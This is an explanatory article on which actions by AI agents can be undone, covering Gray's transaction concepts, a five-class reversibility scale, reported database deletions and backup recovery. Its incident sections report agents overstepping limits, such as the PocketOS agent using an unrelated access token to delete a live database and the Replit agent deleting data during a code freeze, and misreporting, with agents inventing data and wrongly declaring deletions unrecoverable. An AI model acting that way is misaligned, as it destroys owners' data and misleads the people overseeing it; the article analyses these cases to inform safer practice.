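# Which digital actions by AI agents can and cannot be undone

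## What does it mean to undo a digital action?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools. The model only produces text. An ordinary program scans that text for requests in an agreed format, such as to delete a file, send an email, or run a command on the customer database. The program carries out each request, known as a tool call, and passes the result back to the model, which then picks its next step. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a consultation by the US standards agency, similarly describes at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the maker of the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers' agents. Nearly half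 came from software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most.

Undo is simple in a word processor because the program keeps the old text and steps backwards through it. Agents also act on inboxes, bank accounts and shared databases, where "undo" means several different things.

### The agent's record and the world

A running agent changes its own record of the task, which holds its instructions, notes and tool results. It also changes the world outside that record. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls the record the epistemic state and the outside world the world state. The record is only data, so a user can always cut it back. If the user deletes everything after step twelve, the model continues from there as though the later steps had never happened. The world state can be only partly restored, and how much depends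 on what the agent did.

Suppose an agent books a hotel and emails the guest list to an organiser. The user then changes her mind about the city and rewinds the conversation to the start. The conversation no longer shows the booking or the email, but the hotel still has the reservation and the organiser still has the list. These changes are external effects because they happened outside the system that the agent or its user can reset. NIST uses "external state" in the same sense, and asked companies how far they had got in practice in undoing unwanted agent actions.

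Even the record can't always be restored. Some agents keep memories from one task to the next, and a wrong entry can affect many later decisions before anyone notices it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. That count covers correcting a stored fact, undoing a half-finished workflow and reversing an action such as a payment. Mechanisms for reversing payments or deletions were even rarer.

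*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) uses the story of Theseus to show that a log makes some actions reversible but not others. Theseus unwinds a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth, kills the Minotaur and follows the string back out. The string acts as a log that lets him undo his walk, but not the killing.

### Restoring and compensating

Gray was writing about transactions, the all-or-nothing units of work in which a bank or an airline changes its records. Either every step takes effect and the transaction commits, or it aborts and the system removes its effects. Gray sorted actions by what an abort requires. The system does not need to undo an "unprotected" action, such as a change to a temporary file. It must be able to undo a "protected" action, such as an ordinary database update, and it can because it logs the old value. Gray writes of a "real" action that "once done, the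 action cannot be undone." His examples are actions on cash dispensers and airplane wings, and the commitment of a transaction itself.

After that moment, the only remedy is another transaction. If a payroll run underpays someone, a further run pays the difference, which Gray calls a compensating transaction. He points out that accountants have long worked this way. They never alter the books, but annotate the error and add a new entry.

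Gray's 1981 paper applies compensation to committed transactions and advises holding back real actions until the rest of the work is certain. In a later interview, *A Conversation with Jim Gray* in Dr. Dobb's, he applied the word to real actions too. Nobody can undrill a hole or unfire a missile, and someone who has handed over a dollar bill can only ask for it back. In *Jim Gray at IBM*, Bruce Lindsay suggested a compensation for firing the missile: "debit quantity on hand and send apologies." Some further action is nearly always possible, but it may not make up for the first one. Much of the disagreement about how to classify agents' actions is about whether it does.

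The vocabulary for agents follows from here. To restore is to put the earlier state back exactly. Zhai and colleagues write this as an equation: an action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id, which means that doing *a* and then its inverse amounts to doing nothing. Their example is creating a file and then deleting it. Research on automated planning, which *POLAR* (2026) takes as its starting point, asks only that some sequence of actions lead back to the initial state. To compensate is to take a further action that makes up for the first without erasing it, such as cancelling a ticket and paying the fee. An action is irreversible when nobody with access to it can either restore the earlier state or adequately compensate for the change. Deleting the only copy of a set of data is the standard case. (Database researchers have a method, the saga,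 for chaining compensations across many steps.)

### Five classes, R0 to R4

These words don't distinguish the many outcomes between a clean restoration and a total loss. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) divides this range into five classes and suggests a rule for how freely an agent may act in each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Plain example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the call changes nothing outside | Act | Reading a file |
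| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that the acting party controls | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or spend from an agreed budget | Booking a ticket with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Removing someone's access to a system |
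| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation exists | Never without explicit approval | Emailing a confidential document to a client |

A class applies to a particular call made in a particular setting by a particular "principal", the actor whose permissions and recovery options count. If a call has several effects, it takes the class of the effect that is hardest to recover from. The classifier assigns R4 to any call it does not recognise.

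Waghmare and Sufi have also rated several hundred real tools, and the tools' names are a poor guide to the ratings. In Git, the program most software projects use to keep their history, `git_commit` records a change in that history and gets R1. `git_reset`, which empties the queue of changes waiting for the next commit, sounds milder but gets R3. If a programmer had queued only part of a file, adding the file again queues all of it, so she loses her selection. A tool that changes rows in a small SQLite database gets R4 because the database has already committed the change by the time the tool reports back, which is an example of Gray's point about commitment. Yet when Waghmare and Sufi saved the old values beforehand, they could restore the row, provided nobody had changed it since.

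Sources disagree on how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, likewise counts a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification. Anthropic, however, gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action, and Waghmare and Sufi place any intended delivery to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

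Each side seems right about some emails. If a message gives the wrong time for a meeting, a second message with the right time repairs nearly all the harm. If it contains a customer list, a second message doesn't help, because the harm comes from what the recipient now knows. Software that checks only for a call to "send email" may have trouble telling these apart, which is a decent argument for the stricter rule. But that rule also puts a note about running late in the same class as a leaked password.

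### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration (R1). Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The acting party must already have the authority to write that state back on its own. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An agent tidying up a draft contract might overwrite the paragraph on payment terms, changing the client's time to pay from thirty days to ninety.

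If the file is in a folder that only the user can open, and the agent's software copied it before the edit, the edit is R1. The user can restore the old version because the copy holds the whole paragraph and she has permission to write to the file, and nobody else has read it. Without the copy, she could at best rewrite the old wording from memory, even though the folder is private.

Put the same contract on a shared drive that keeps old versions. The old paragraph still exists in full, but who may bring it back depends on the drive's settings. If only the file's owner can restore a version, the user has to go and ask, and the edit has slipped to R3. A log of every change would prove what the paragraph used to be, but would not give her the right to reinstate it. Then there are the colleagues. If one of them has read "ninety days" and arranged the firm's cash flow around it, putting the text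 back does not put the cash flow back. (It may also wipe out whatever that colleague has written in the file since.)

Now suppose the agent makes the same edit as in the other two cases, but the contract goes out to the client before anyone notices the error. The saved copy is complete, the user has full rights over her file, and she can quickly change ninety back to thirty. But the client still holds a contract that offers ninety. For the client's knowledge, this is R4, and a correction works only if the client accepts it.

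Rolling back a computer after a failure does not roll back the outside world, a problem engineers knew about long before AI agents. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, gives the examples of a printer, which cannot take back a character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has paid out. Gray's transactions hide their changes from one another until they commit, for a similar reason. If one transaction reads another's uncommitted change and then commits, undoing that change would mean undoing work that is already final.

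*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email server the authors built that an administrator could wind back, repair and then run forward again. This could change results that users had already seen. For example, a repaired spam filter might remove a message that a user had already read. Brown and Patterson aimed to manage only these differences. If no one had yet seen the original result, they considered a change acceptable, even desirable, because it was the benefit of the repair.

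### Undo windows and residue

All of these conditions can lapse. The undo window is the time during which someone can still cancel an action, or during which its earlier state still exists. For the contract on the shared drive, the window closes when the drive deletes the old version or when somebody sends the file, whichever happens first. Gray's advice to hold back real actions creates a window on purpose, since the machine pays out no cash until the transaction is certain to go through. He also gives an example of a window closing, in which a bird eats the trail of crumbs that Hansel and Gretel left to retrace their steps. Gray calls this the first log failure.

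Residue is what remains of an action after someone has undone it, such as a cancellation fee, a log entry or a reader's knowledge. Zhai and colleagues mention the computing and time the agent used, which nobody gets back even when the rollback is perfect. Some residue is nearly trivial. When Waghmare and Sufi had a tool create a database table that numbers its own rows, and then deleted the table, an empty internal bookkeeping table stayed behind. This prevented exact restoration, which illustrates why they rate table creation R2. An action is R2 rather than R1 if any difference remains, but the boundary between R2 and the classes above it is partly a judgement, since the principal has to accept that difference.

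### Reversibility is not severity

Whether an action can be undone does not determine how much harm it does. Suppose an agent pays the wrong supplier the day before payday, which empties the company's account. The payment is compensable, and the supplier refunds it in full ten days later, but in the meantime the staff go unpaid and some miss their rent. If the same agent texts "running five minutes late" to a stranger, nobody can make the stranger unread it, but the mistake is harmless.

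For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi do not offer their classes as a replacement for judgements of severity. Other schemes also separate severity from reversibility. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for judging risky agent behaviour, rates an action's intrinsic harm on one scale, where a transfer of $500,000 is worse than one of $500. It rates the chance of restoring what the action affected on another, where a soft-deleted file with instant recovery counts as fully reversible. Anthropic scored the risk of each tool call from 1 to 10 and assessed irreversibility separately.

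*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) defines expected harm as the probability that an agent takes a harmful action, times the severity of the harm if it does, times the "blast radius", or how widely people feel the harm. It divides the harm into a reversible and an irreversible part, and better undo tools reduce only the reversible part. According to the model's central theorem, neither review nor undo can substitute for preventing irreversible harm by removing the agent's means of causing it.

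Some sources tie reversibility and harm more closely together. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, a 2026 classification of AI harms, treats irreversibility as making a harm ethically worse because it rules out repair or compensation. Under the EU's AI Act, harm affects whether an outcome counts as easily reversible. The Act, in the wording reproduced by myctrl.tools' *Article 7.2(i)*, lists how easily someone can correct or reverse an AI system's outcome as a separate criterion, but excludes outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights from those considered easily reversible. A hospital might restore a wrongly deleted prescription from a backup within the hour, but if the patient missed a dose and fell ill, the outcome would still not count as easily reversible under the Act.

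## Which destructive agent commands have been reported, and what was recovered?

Irreversible actions seem to be a small part of what agents do. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the sampled tool calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading their customers' calls, so they had Claude judge each call from its context and checked its judgements against internal data where they could. But whether an action can be undone often depends on facts outside the call. For example, a request to delete a database looks the same whether or not the hosting company keeps an off-site backup. Claude also couldn't reliably tell a real action from a test, so some of the calls it labelled irreversible may have changed nothing.

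The estimate is also so small that a low error rate could distort it. If Claude had wrongly marked one in every 200 reversible calls as irreversible, that error alone would have produced a figure of 0.5%. Missed irreversible calls would make the figure too low. The estimate probably supports nothing more precise than "somewhere around one in a hundred."

If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, every billion calls would still include eight million that nobody can undo. If those calls were spread at random, a job of 50 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33). But their frequency depends on the agent's work. An agent that edits code may go for weeks without making one, while an agent that answers customers makes one with every reply. Anthropic's sample leans towards coding agents because it drew individual calls, and a single coding job can involve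 many file edits.

The 0.8% estimates how often a mistake would be hard to repair, not how often agents make one. Most emails to customers are sent intentionally, and they are just as irreversible as those sent by mistake. The evidence on actual mistakes is a handful of publicly reported incidents.

### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language instructions, deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, had already declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change on the live system. Fortune reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

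Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July and asked the agent about getting the data back. The agent replied that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. The next day he posted, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

He could have found this out sooner, because Replit's introductory documentation, as The Stack pointed out, already described a rollback that reverts "any database changes" along with the code. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had backups and a one-click restore for a whole project. He also announced that Replit would start separating development databases from live ones. The documented rollback applied to the development environment, so the lack of separation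 that let the agent delete the live data may also have allowed the rollback to restore it.

This account comes mainly from Lemkin's own posts, although Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and The Stack doubted that "production" was the right word for a project he had built so quickly. These doubts don't change the point about recovery. Lemkin had already complained that the agent was inventing data and reports, but he still believed what it told him about the rollback. He later told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged its answer.

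### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system. The next day, the founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

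When a login credential didn't match, the agent searched for another and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave control over everything PocketOS had at Railway, its hosting company. The agent used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, which deleted the virtual disk holding the live database. Railway kept the disk's routine backups on the same disk, so the request deleted those too, all in nine seconds.

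On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored his newest usable backup, which was three months old, and spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. News reports from that stage, such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, described months of data as wiped out.

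Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, agree that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of their making contact on the Sunday (both quoted in Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described the recovery as "apparently in full".

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explains that besides the backups customers can see, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. It keeps these whether or not the customer has set up any backups. The agent's request also removed the backup entries from the customer's screen, so PocketOS appeared to have none. Crane was right that he had nothing newer than three months, but a newer copy existed that only Railway's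 staff could access. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, the deletion had looked like R4 (irreversible) but was actually R3 (recoverable with someone else's help). Nobody could restore the lost Saturday, though, and any bookings that customers had entered in the old copy would have needed merging with the recovered one.

Other Railway customers got different answers. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer deleted the wrong disk with the same `volumeDelete` request and asked for any copy from before that evening (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Neither Abdelwahab's post nor Cooper's statement explains the difference. The employee may have relied on the documentation without checking the disaster backups. Publicity may also have mattered, since Crane's post had 6.8 million views within days, while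 the other customer was asking on a support forum. Around the time of the PocketOS recovery, another customer asked the same forum about infrastructure-level snapshots and was told that Railway does not offer them (nouvic, 2026, *Production PostgreSQL data loss, need recovery assistance*).

A later case shows a firmer limit on recovery. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), a customer who had lost every table in a database asked for the treatment PocketOS got. The accepted answer was that the cases differed because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole disk, which Railway guards against, while here the disk was intact and the database had carried out a valid instruction from its owner.

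According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), deletions made with `volumeDelete` now take effect only after 48 hours, as deletions on Railway's website already did. If the agent had sent the same request in May, Crane would have had two days to cancel it himself.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Two months before the PocketOS deletion, something similar happened to Alexey Grigorev on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online data courses. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which he wrote as alexeyondata, is the most detailed of these accounts.

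Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to AWS with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform records everything it has created in a state file. That file was still on Grigorev's old laptop, so Terraform began creating a second copy of infrastructure that already existed. He noticed, stopped it, and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

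While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old state file across, and the agent replaced the current one with it without his noticing. The agent then proposed finishing the clean-up with `terraform destroy`, which removes everything listed in the state file, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items one at a time. That sounded right to Grigorev. But the old file listed the live course platform, so the command removed its servers, its network and a database with two and a half years of students' homework and projects. The same command would have been fairly harmless with the other file in place.

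The automatic snapshots had disappeared along with the database. Grigorev could see in the event log that AWS had made one at 2 a.m. that day, but he couldn't open it. Around midnight he upgraded to a more expensive support plan to get a faster response. About half an hour later, AWS staff confirmed that they had a snapshot that did not appear in his console. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, recovering data that included a table with 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev rebuilt the rest of the infrastructure with Terraform while he waited.

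Grigorev writes that AWS restored everything. If the snapshot was the one from 2 a.m., it would not have held answers that students submitted later that day. The recovery also left him with a support plan that adds about 10% to his AWS bill. He blames himself. The agent had advised him to keep the two projects in separate Terraform set-ups, and he overruled it to save perhaps five or ten dollars a month.

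### Three reports from autumn 2026

The evidence for the later incidents is weaker. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, from September 2026, repeats a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The only source is a Reddit post that is no longer up. Nobody else has confirmed the numbers, and it is unclear whether the developer recovered any files.

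In October the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, about a month before its premiere (summarised in Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the production company had given the agent access to the server holding the edited material, and that the agent had erased many hundreds of days of work.

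The broadcaster, TV4, disputes this. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed the "human factor" and a failed backup, and denied that an AI agent had "acted independently" (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Landymore notes that her denial does not rule out AI involvement. By 19 October, TV4 was denying the report about a rogue agent (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The report relies on anonymous sources, and TV4 has an interest in denying it, so I would not count the case as an agent's deletion on this evidence.

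Both sides agree that the raw footage survives but that the editors have to cut the whole season again rather than restore the lost edit. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives 2027 as the new premiere date.

In the November case, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* relays Baude's own account, which he shared as a warning to others. The files were later recovered through Dropbox, an online storage service.

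### Who could bring the data back

| Case | Command | Lost at first | What came back | Who could restore it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deletion of a live database; exact command unpublished | Records on over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | The data, by rollback | Lemkin, with Replit's own feature | About a day |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | `terraform destroy` | Course platform, database and visible snapshots | The database, from a hidden snapshot; Grigorev rebuilt the rest | AWS staff | 24 hours |
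| PocketOS, April 2026 | `volumeDelete` | Live database and the backups on its disk | The database, apparently in full | Railway staff | About two days, but 30 minutes after contact |
| Reddit post, September 2026 | Deletion of project files | 48,218 files | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Swedish television, October 2026 (agent's role disputed) | Deletion on a server | Finished edit of a season | None of the edit; raw footage survived | Nobody; editors must redo the work | Premiere moved to 2027 |
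| Law professor, November 2026 | Deletion of files during page renumbering | A year of lecture notes and a syllabus | The files | Recovered through Dropbox | Unclear |

In each of the four cases where the data was recovered, a copy had survived on a company's servers. The television edit was lost because the backup had failed. In the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, the customer could neither see nor delete the surviving copy. An agent that holds its owner's credentials can generally destroy whatever its owner can, including backups. Grigorev and Crane could not restore the data themselves because they had no access to those copies, but this also kept the copies safe from their agents.

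Grigorev's and Crane's recoveries don't mean that a provider usually has a spare copy or will look for one. Grigorev paid for faster support, and Crane's case drew wide attention in the industry. The users on Railway's forum had neither advantage, and they mostly received an explanation of why their data was gone.

The agents gave unreliable accounts of what their commands would affect and whether the data could be recovered. The Replit agent wrongly declared recovery impossible. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain itself, it replied that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the test system. It also called deleting a database volume the most "irreversible action possible", but the data was back within two days. Crane presents this reply as a written confession. I would give it less weight, because a model composes such an answer from the text in front of it. Nothing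 in that text described Railway's disaster backups, and the model had no way to look them up. An agent's report that data is gone for good is usually evidence only that its own tools can't reach a copy.

The people involved also had trouble finding out what could be recovered. Grigorev's console showed no snapshots, Crane's showed no backups, and Railway took more than a day to give Crane an answer.

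Speed makes the mistakes harder to catch. Anthropic found that as users of Claude Code gain experience, they approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt more often. The share of sessions with full automatic approval rises from roughly 20% among newer users to over 40% by their 750th session. Interrupting can work well when an agent spends half an hour rewriting a program, but it is little help against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

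### Why collections of incidents give no rate

Several organisations collect such cases, but their totals are not reliable evidence of a trend or of the level of risk. Cyera, which has collected 188 cases, sells data-security products and so benefits when the problem looks large.

Even a neutral collection can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many times agents deleted something in the same period. The 188 cases could be one in ten thousand deletions or one in a billion. The count is also unreliable, because a case is included only when somebody describes it in public and a journalist or an editor picks it up, and a company that quietly restores a backup has no reason to tell anyone. Anthropic's study does have a denominator, but its 0.8% counts wanted and unwanted actions together, on one company's models, so dividing one source's number by the other's would be meaningless.

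Collections also tend to preserve the first version of a story. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has an entry titled *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Its AI-written summary still records "significant data loss" and does not mention that the data was recovered. The entry also lists real estate among the affected industries, although PocketOS mainly serves car rental firms. Crane's own post lists earlier cases in which Cursor's agent destroyed people's work, including a user's dissertation, but does not say whether any of them got it back.

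## When can deleted data be brought back?

In the reported incidents, recovery depended on whether a copy had survived somewhere. That depends on how the system deletes data and which protections its owner had turned on beforehand. Most systems first remove the means of finding the data and remove the data itself later. The delay can be under a minute for a file on a laptop or three months for an encryption key.

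### Files on a computer

When someone drags a file to the trash, the computer only moves it to another folder. Agents mostly work through a command line, where the usual command, `rm`, skips the trash and removes the file's name from its folder. If no other name points to the file and no program has it open, the file system marks its space as free but does not wipe the contents.

On a magnetic hard disk, a deleted file's contents stay until the computer writes something else over them. Recovery programs look for them by "carving", which means scanning the raw disk for the byte patterns that mark the beginning and end of known file types.

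Carving is much less reliable on solid-state drives (SSDs). Flash memory can't write over old data directly, so the drive has to erase a block before reusing it, which is slow. To let the drive do this ahead of time, the operating system sends a TRIM command listing the blocks that no longer hold useful data. The drive then erases those blocks in the background.

King and Vidas (2011), in *Empirical Analysis of Solid State Disk Data Retention*, tested how much deleted data they could recover from 15 SSDs and one hard disk. Six of the SSDs supported the TRIM command. Under Windows 7, the only system in the test that sent the command, they recovered none of a deleted 650 MB file from those six drives and at most a little over a quarter of a small text file. Under Windows XP, they recovered nearly everything from the same six drives after an ordinary deletion.

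More recent tests found big differences between manufacturers. Hadi, Khan and Harris (2023), in *SSD Forensic*, deleted files with TRIM on and copied the drives a minute, an hour and 12 hours later. They recovered none of 115 files intact from a Micron drive, where the damage began within the first minute. From a SanDisk drive they recovered 8 of 10 files between 2 and 5 GB, but only 16 of 70 files under 100 MB, the size of most files in a typical project folder.

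Switching the computer off doesn't reliably save deleted data. Hadi and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which a drive resumed erasing as soon as it had power again, even when connected through a device that blocks all writing from the computer. Another experiment they review found slightly better odds of recovery on Linux, which many servers run, because the Linux file system sent its TRIM commands in batches, so a file deleted just after one batch could survive until the next.

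TRIM often doesn't reach drives connected by USB (Hadi and colleagues write that it never does, though some newer enclosures pass it on). When it doesn't, recovery can work well. In *Static Forensic Analysis of File Carving on SSDs*, Dahlan, Yudhana and Yuliansyah (2026) wiped files from two externally connected SSDs and report that TRIM was off on the external drive. One recovery program returned 81 of 88 files unchanged, and another returned 46.

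Even a successful carve loses file names and dates. Carving also works best on formats with a recognisable beginning, such as photos and PDFs, and source code, which is plain text, has none. Someone who carved a deleted software project would, at best, get thousands of unnamed fragments. Anything that writes to the disk before recovery can destroy more of the data, including an agent installing recovery tools.

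A snapshot is a more reliable way to recover deleted data. It records the state of a whole disk at one moment, and the file system won't reuse or TRIM the blocks that the snapshot refers to. A Mac with Time Machine switched on takes a local snapshot about once an hour and keeps it for about a day. A file that an agent deletes at 15:10 is probably in the 15:00 snapshot, but a file created at 15:10 and deleted at 15:50 won't be in any of them. The snapshots are on the same disk as the files, so erasing the disk removes both.

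Folders that sync to an online service pass the deletion on to every connected device, so the copy on a second laptop disappears too. The files may still be in the service's own store of deleted files and older versions, which Dropbox and Google Drive generally keep for about 30 days on personal plans. The law professor got the lecture notes back from Dropbox, but it could not have restored files outside the synced folder.

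### Versions and soft deletion in cloud storage

Companies keep large collections of files in storage services such as Amazon's S3, where each file is an "object" in a container called a bucket. A delete request removes the object if S3's versioning setting is off. If versioning is on, S3 keeps every earlier version and puts an empty placeholder, called a delete marker, on top.

According to AWS's *Working with delete markers*, anyone who requests an object hidden by a delete marker gets an ordinary "404 Not Found" error. The only hint that the marker exists is an extra line in the response. The data is still there, and deleting the marker brings the object back. An agent that checked its work by requesting the object could easily report a permanent loss that had not happened.

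Permanently deleting a version requires a request that names its ID. An owner can therefore let an agent delete objects but not versions, so that every deletion the agent makes can be undone. But versioning is off by default, according to AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning*. It also costs money, because S3 stores and bills each version as a full copy.

Google and Microsoft use "soft delete", which hides a deleted object for a fixed period before removing it. Google Cloud turns this on for new buckets with a period of seven days, during which nobody can permanently delete the object. Changing the setting affects only later deletions, so an agent that deletes a folder and then switches soft delete off has not destroyed the folder.

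On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, soft delete is on by default for storage accounts created through the website and off for those created with Microsoft's command-line tools. Agents usually work with command-line tools, so the accounts they set up are less likely to have this protection than accounts that people set up through the website.

| Service | Default for new storage | Possible settings | Not covered |
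|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 versioning | Off | If on, S3 keeps versions until a person or an expiry rule deletes them | Versions that someone deletes by ID |
| Google Cloud Storage soft delete | On, 7 days | 7 to 90 days, or off | Deletion of the whole project |
| Azure Blob Storage soft delete | On from the website, off from PowerShell and the Azure CLI | 1 to 365 days, or off | Deletion of the whole account |

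The last column matters because an agent can delete at more than one level. On Azure, soft delete for files does not cover deletion of the container that holds them. Microsoft offers a separate setting for containers and recommends a lock on the account. Soft delete for files also misses some overwrites, including those a virtual machine makes to certain older types of disk.

Restoring a deleted file can overwrite a newer one. If an agent deletes `prices.csv`, a colleague uploads a new file with that name, and someone then restores the old one, Google's service may replace the colleague's file. The service soft-deletes the replaced file, so the colleague can still get it back for the rest of the week.

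These settings protect against mistakes, but not against someone with enough permissions who keeps trying to delete the data. Locked retention, which S3 calls Object Lock, is meant for that case. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In governance mode, only users with a special permission can delete a locked version before its retention period ends. The S3 website uses that permission automatically, so a privileged user who clicks "delete" may not notice the lock. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the version or shorten the period, not even the root user, who otherwise has full access to the account. The only way around it is to close the AWS account.

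S3 Object Lock applies to a version of an object, not to its name, so an agent can still place a delete marker over a locked file. S3 returns a success response and the file disappears from the ordinary listing, but the locked version is unchanged.

AWS now also offers locks without a fixed end date. The owner sets a duration, say 30 days, which begins only when someone releases a hold. AWS suggests using this as a recovery window for accidental deletions. It suits agents quite well because nobody knows in advance when an agent will delete the wrong thing.

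### Databases after the commit

Databases still use transactions of the kind Gray described. Until an agent sends the command `COMMIT`, it can take back a deletion of the wrong rows with a single word, `ROLLBACK`. Afterwards the transaction is over, and `ROLLBACK` has nothing left to act on. (The Replit rollback that rescued Lemkin's data is a different feature.)

A database deletion can be rolled back only until it is committed, which often happens before anyone can step in. Unless a program opens a transaction, most databases commit each command as soon as it finishes. An agent that sends one command per tool call has therefore usually committed the deletion by the time it reads the result. Some databases, such as MySQL, commit the deletion of a table immediately even inside an open transaction, while PostgreSQL allows it to be rolled back.

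Once the deletion is final, the owner needs a copy to recover the data. A nightly backup taken at 02:00 would restore the table but not the changes made since. Point-in-time recovery can restore those changes too, using the database's log. PostgreSQL writes every change to this log so that it can recover after a crash. If an administrator also saves the log elsewhere, the database can start from the 02:00 copy and repeat the later changes in order, stopping at any chosen moment, such as the second before the deletion.

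PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* lists several limits on restoring data to an earlier point in time. The chosen point must come after the base backup finished, and the log must be unbroken from the backup to that point. The method restores every database on the server and can't restore a single table on its own.

That last limit greatly affects the consequences of a recovery. Suppose an online shop takes six orders a minute. At 14:00 an agent cleaning up the database deletes a table of customers' loyalty points because it assumes the table is unused. The shop keeps taking orders, because they are stored in another table. At 16:30 a customer complains that her points have vanished. By then the shop has taken another 900 valid orders (150 minutes × 6).

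The administrator could restore in place, replacing the live server with its state at 13:59:59. The points come back, but every other table also returns to 13:59:59, and the 900 orders disappear. At $40 each, those are $36,000 in paid orders that the shop has no record of. New orders will reuse order numbers that already appear in other customers' confirmation emails. The shop is also closed during the recovery. If replaying twelve hours of changes takes 40 minutes, the shop turns away about 240 more orders.

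Alternatively, the administrator could restore to a separate server. She starts a second machine from the 02:00 copy, replays the log to 13:59:59, copies out only the loyalty table and loads it into the live database. All 900 orders survive and the shop stays open. The restored table lacks the points those orders should have earned, but she can calculate them from the orders. At one point per dollar, they total 36,000. The shop will need to apologize to customers who tried and failed to spend points that afternoon.

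Merging is this simple only because nobody could write to the table after the deletion. If the agent had instead halved every balance, the shop would have kept adding points to the wrong numbers. A customer with 800 points would have dropped to 400, and a $30 order would then have raised her balance to 430. Her correct balance would be 830, so both the live figure of 430 and the restored figure of 800 would be wrong. Someone would have to work out the correct balance for each customer who bought anything that afternoon.

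An administrator who has already restored in place may still be able to save the orders. PostgreSQL's manual advises copying the damaged database before restoring, if there is room. After a recovery, PostgreSQL also starts a new "timeline", labelling its log files differently so that they can't overwrite the earlier ones. If the old log is intact, the administrator can rebuild the original history up to 16:30 on another machine and take the 900 orders from there.

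### What defeats backups

PocketOS had backups, but they were on the disk that its agent deleted. Local snapshots on a laptop have the same weakness. A backup on the same disk as the original data can reverse a mistaken edit, but it is lost if the whole disk is deleted.

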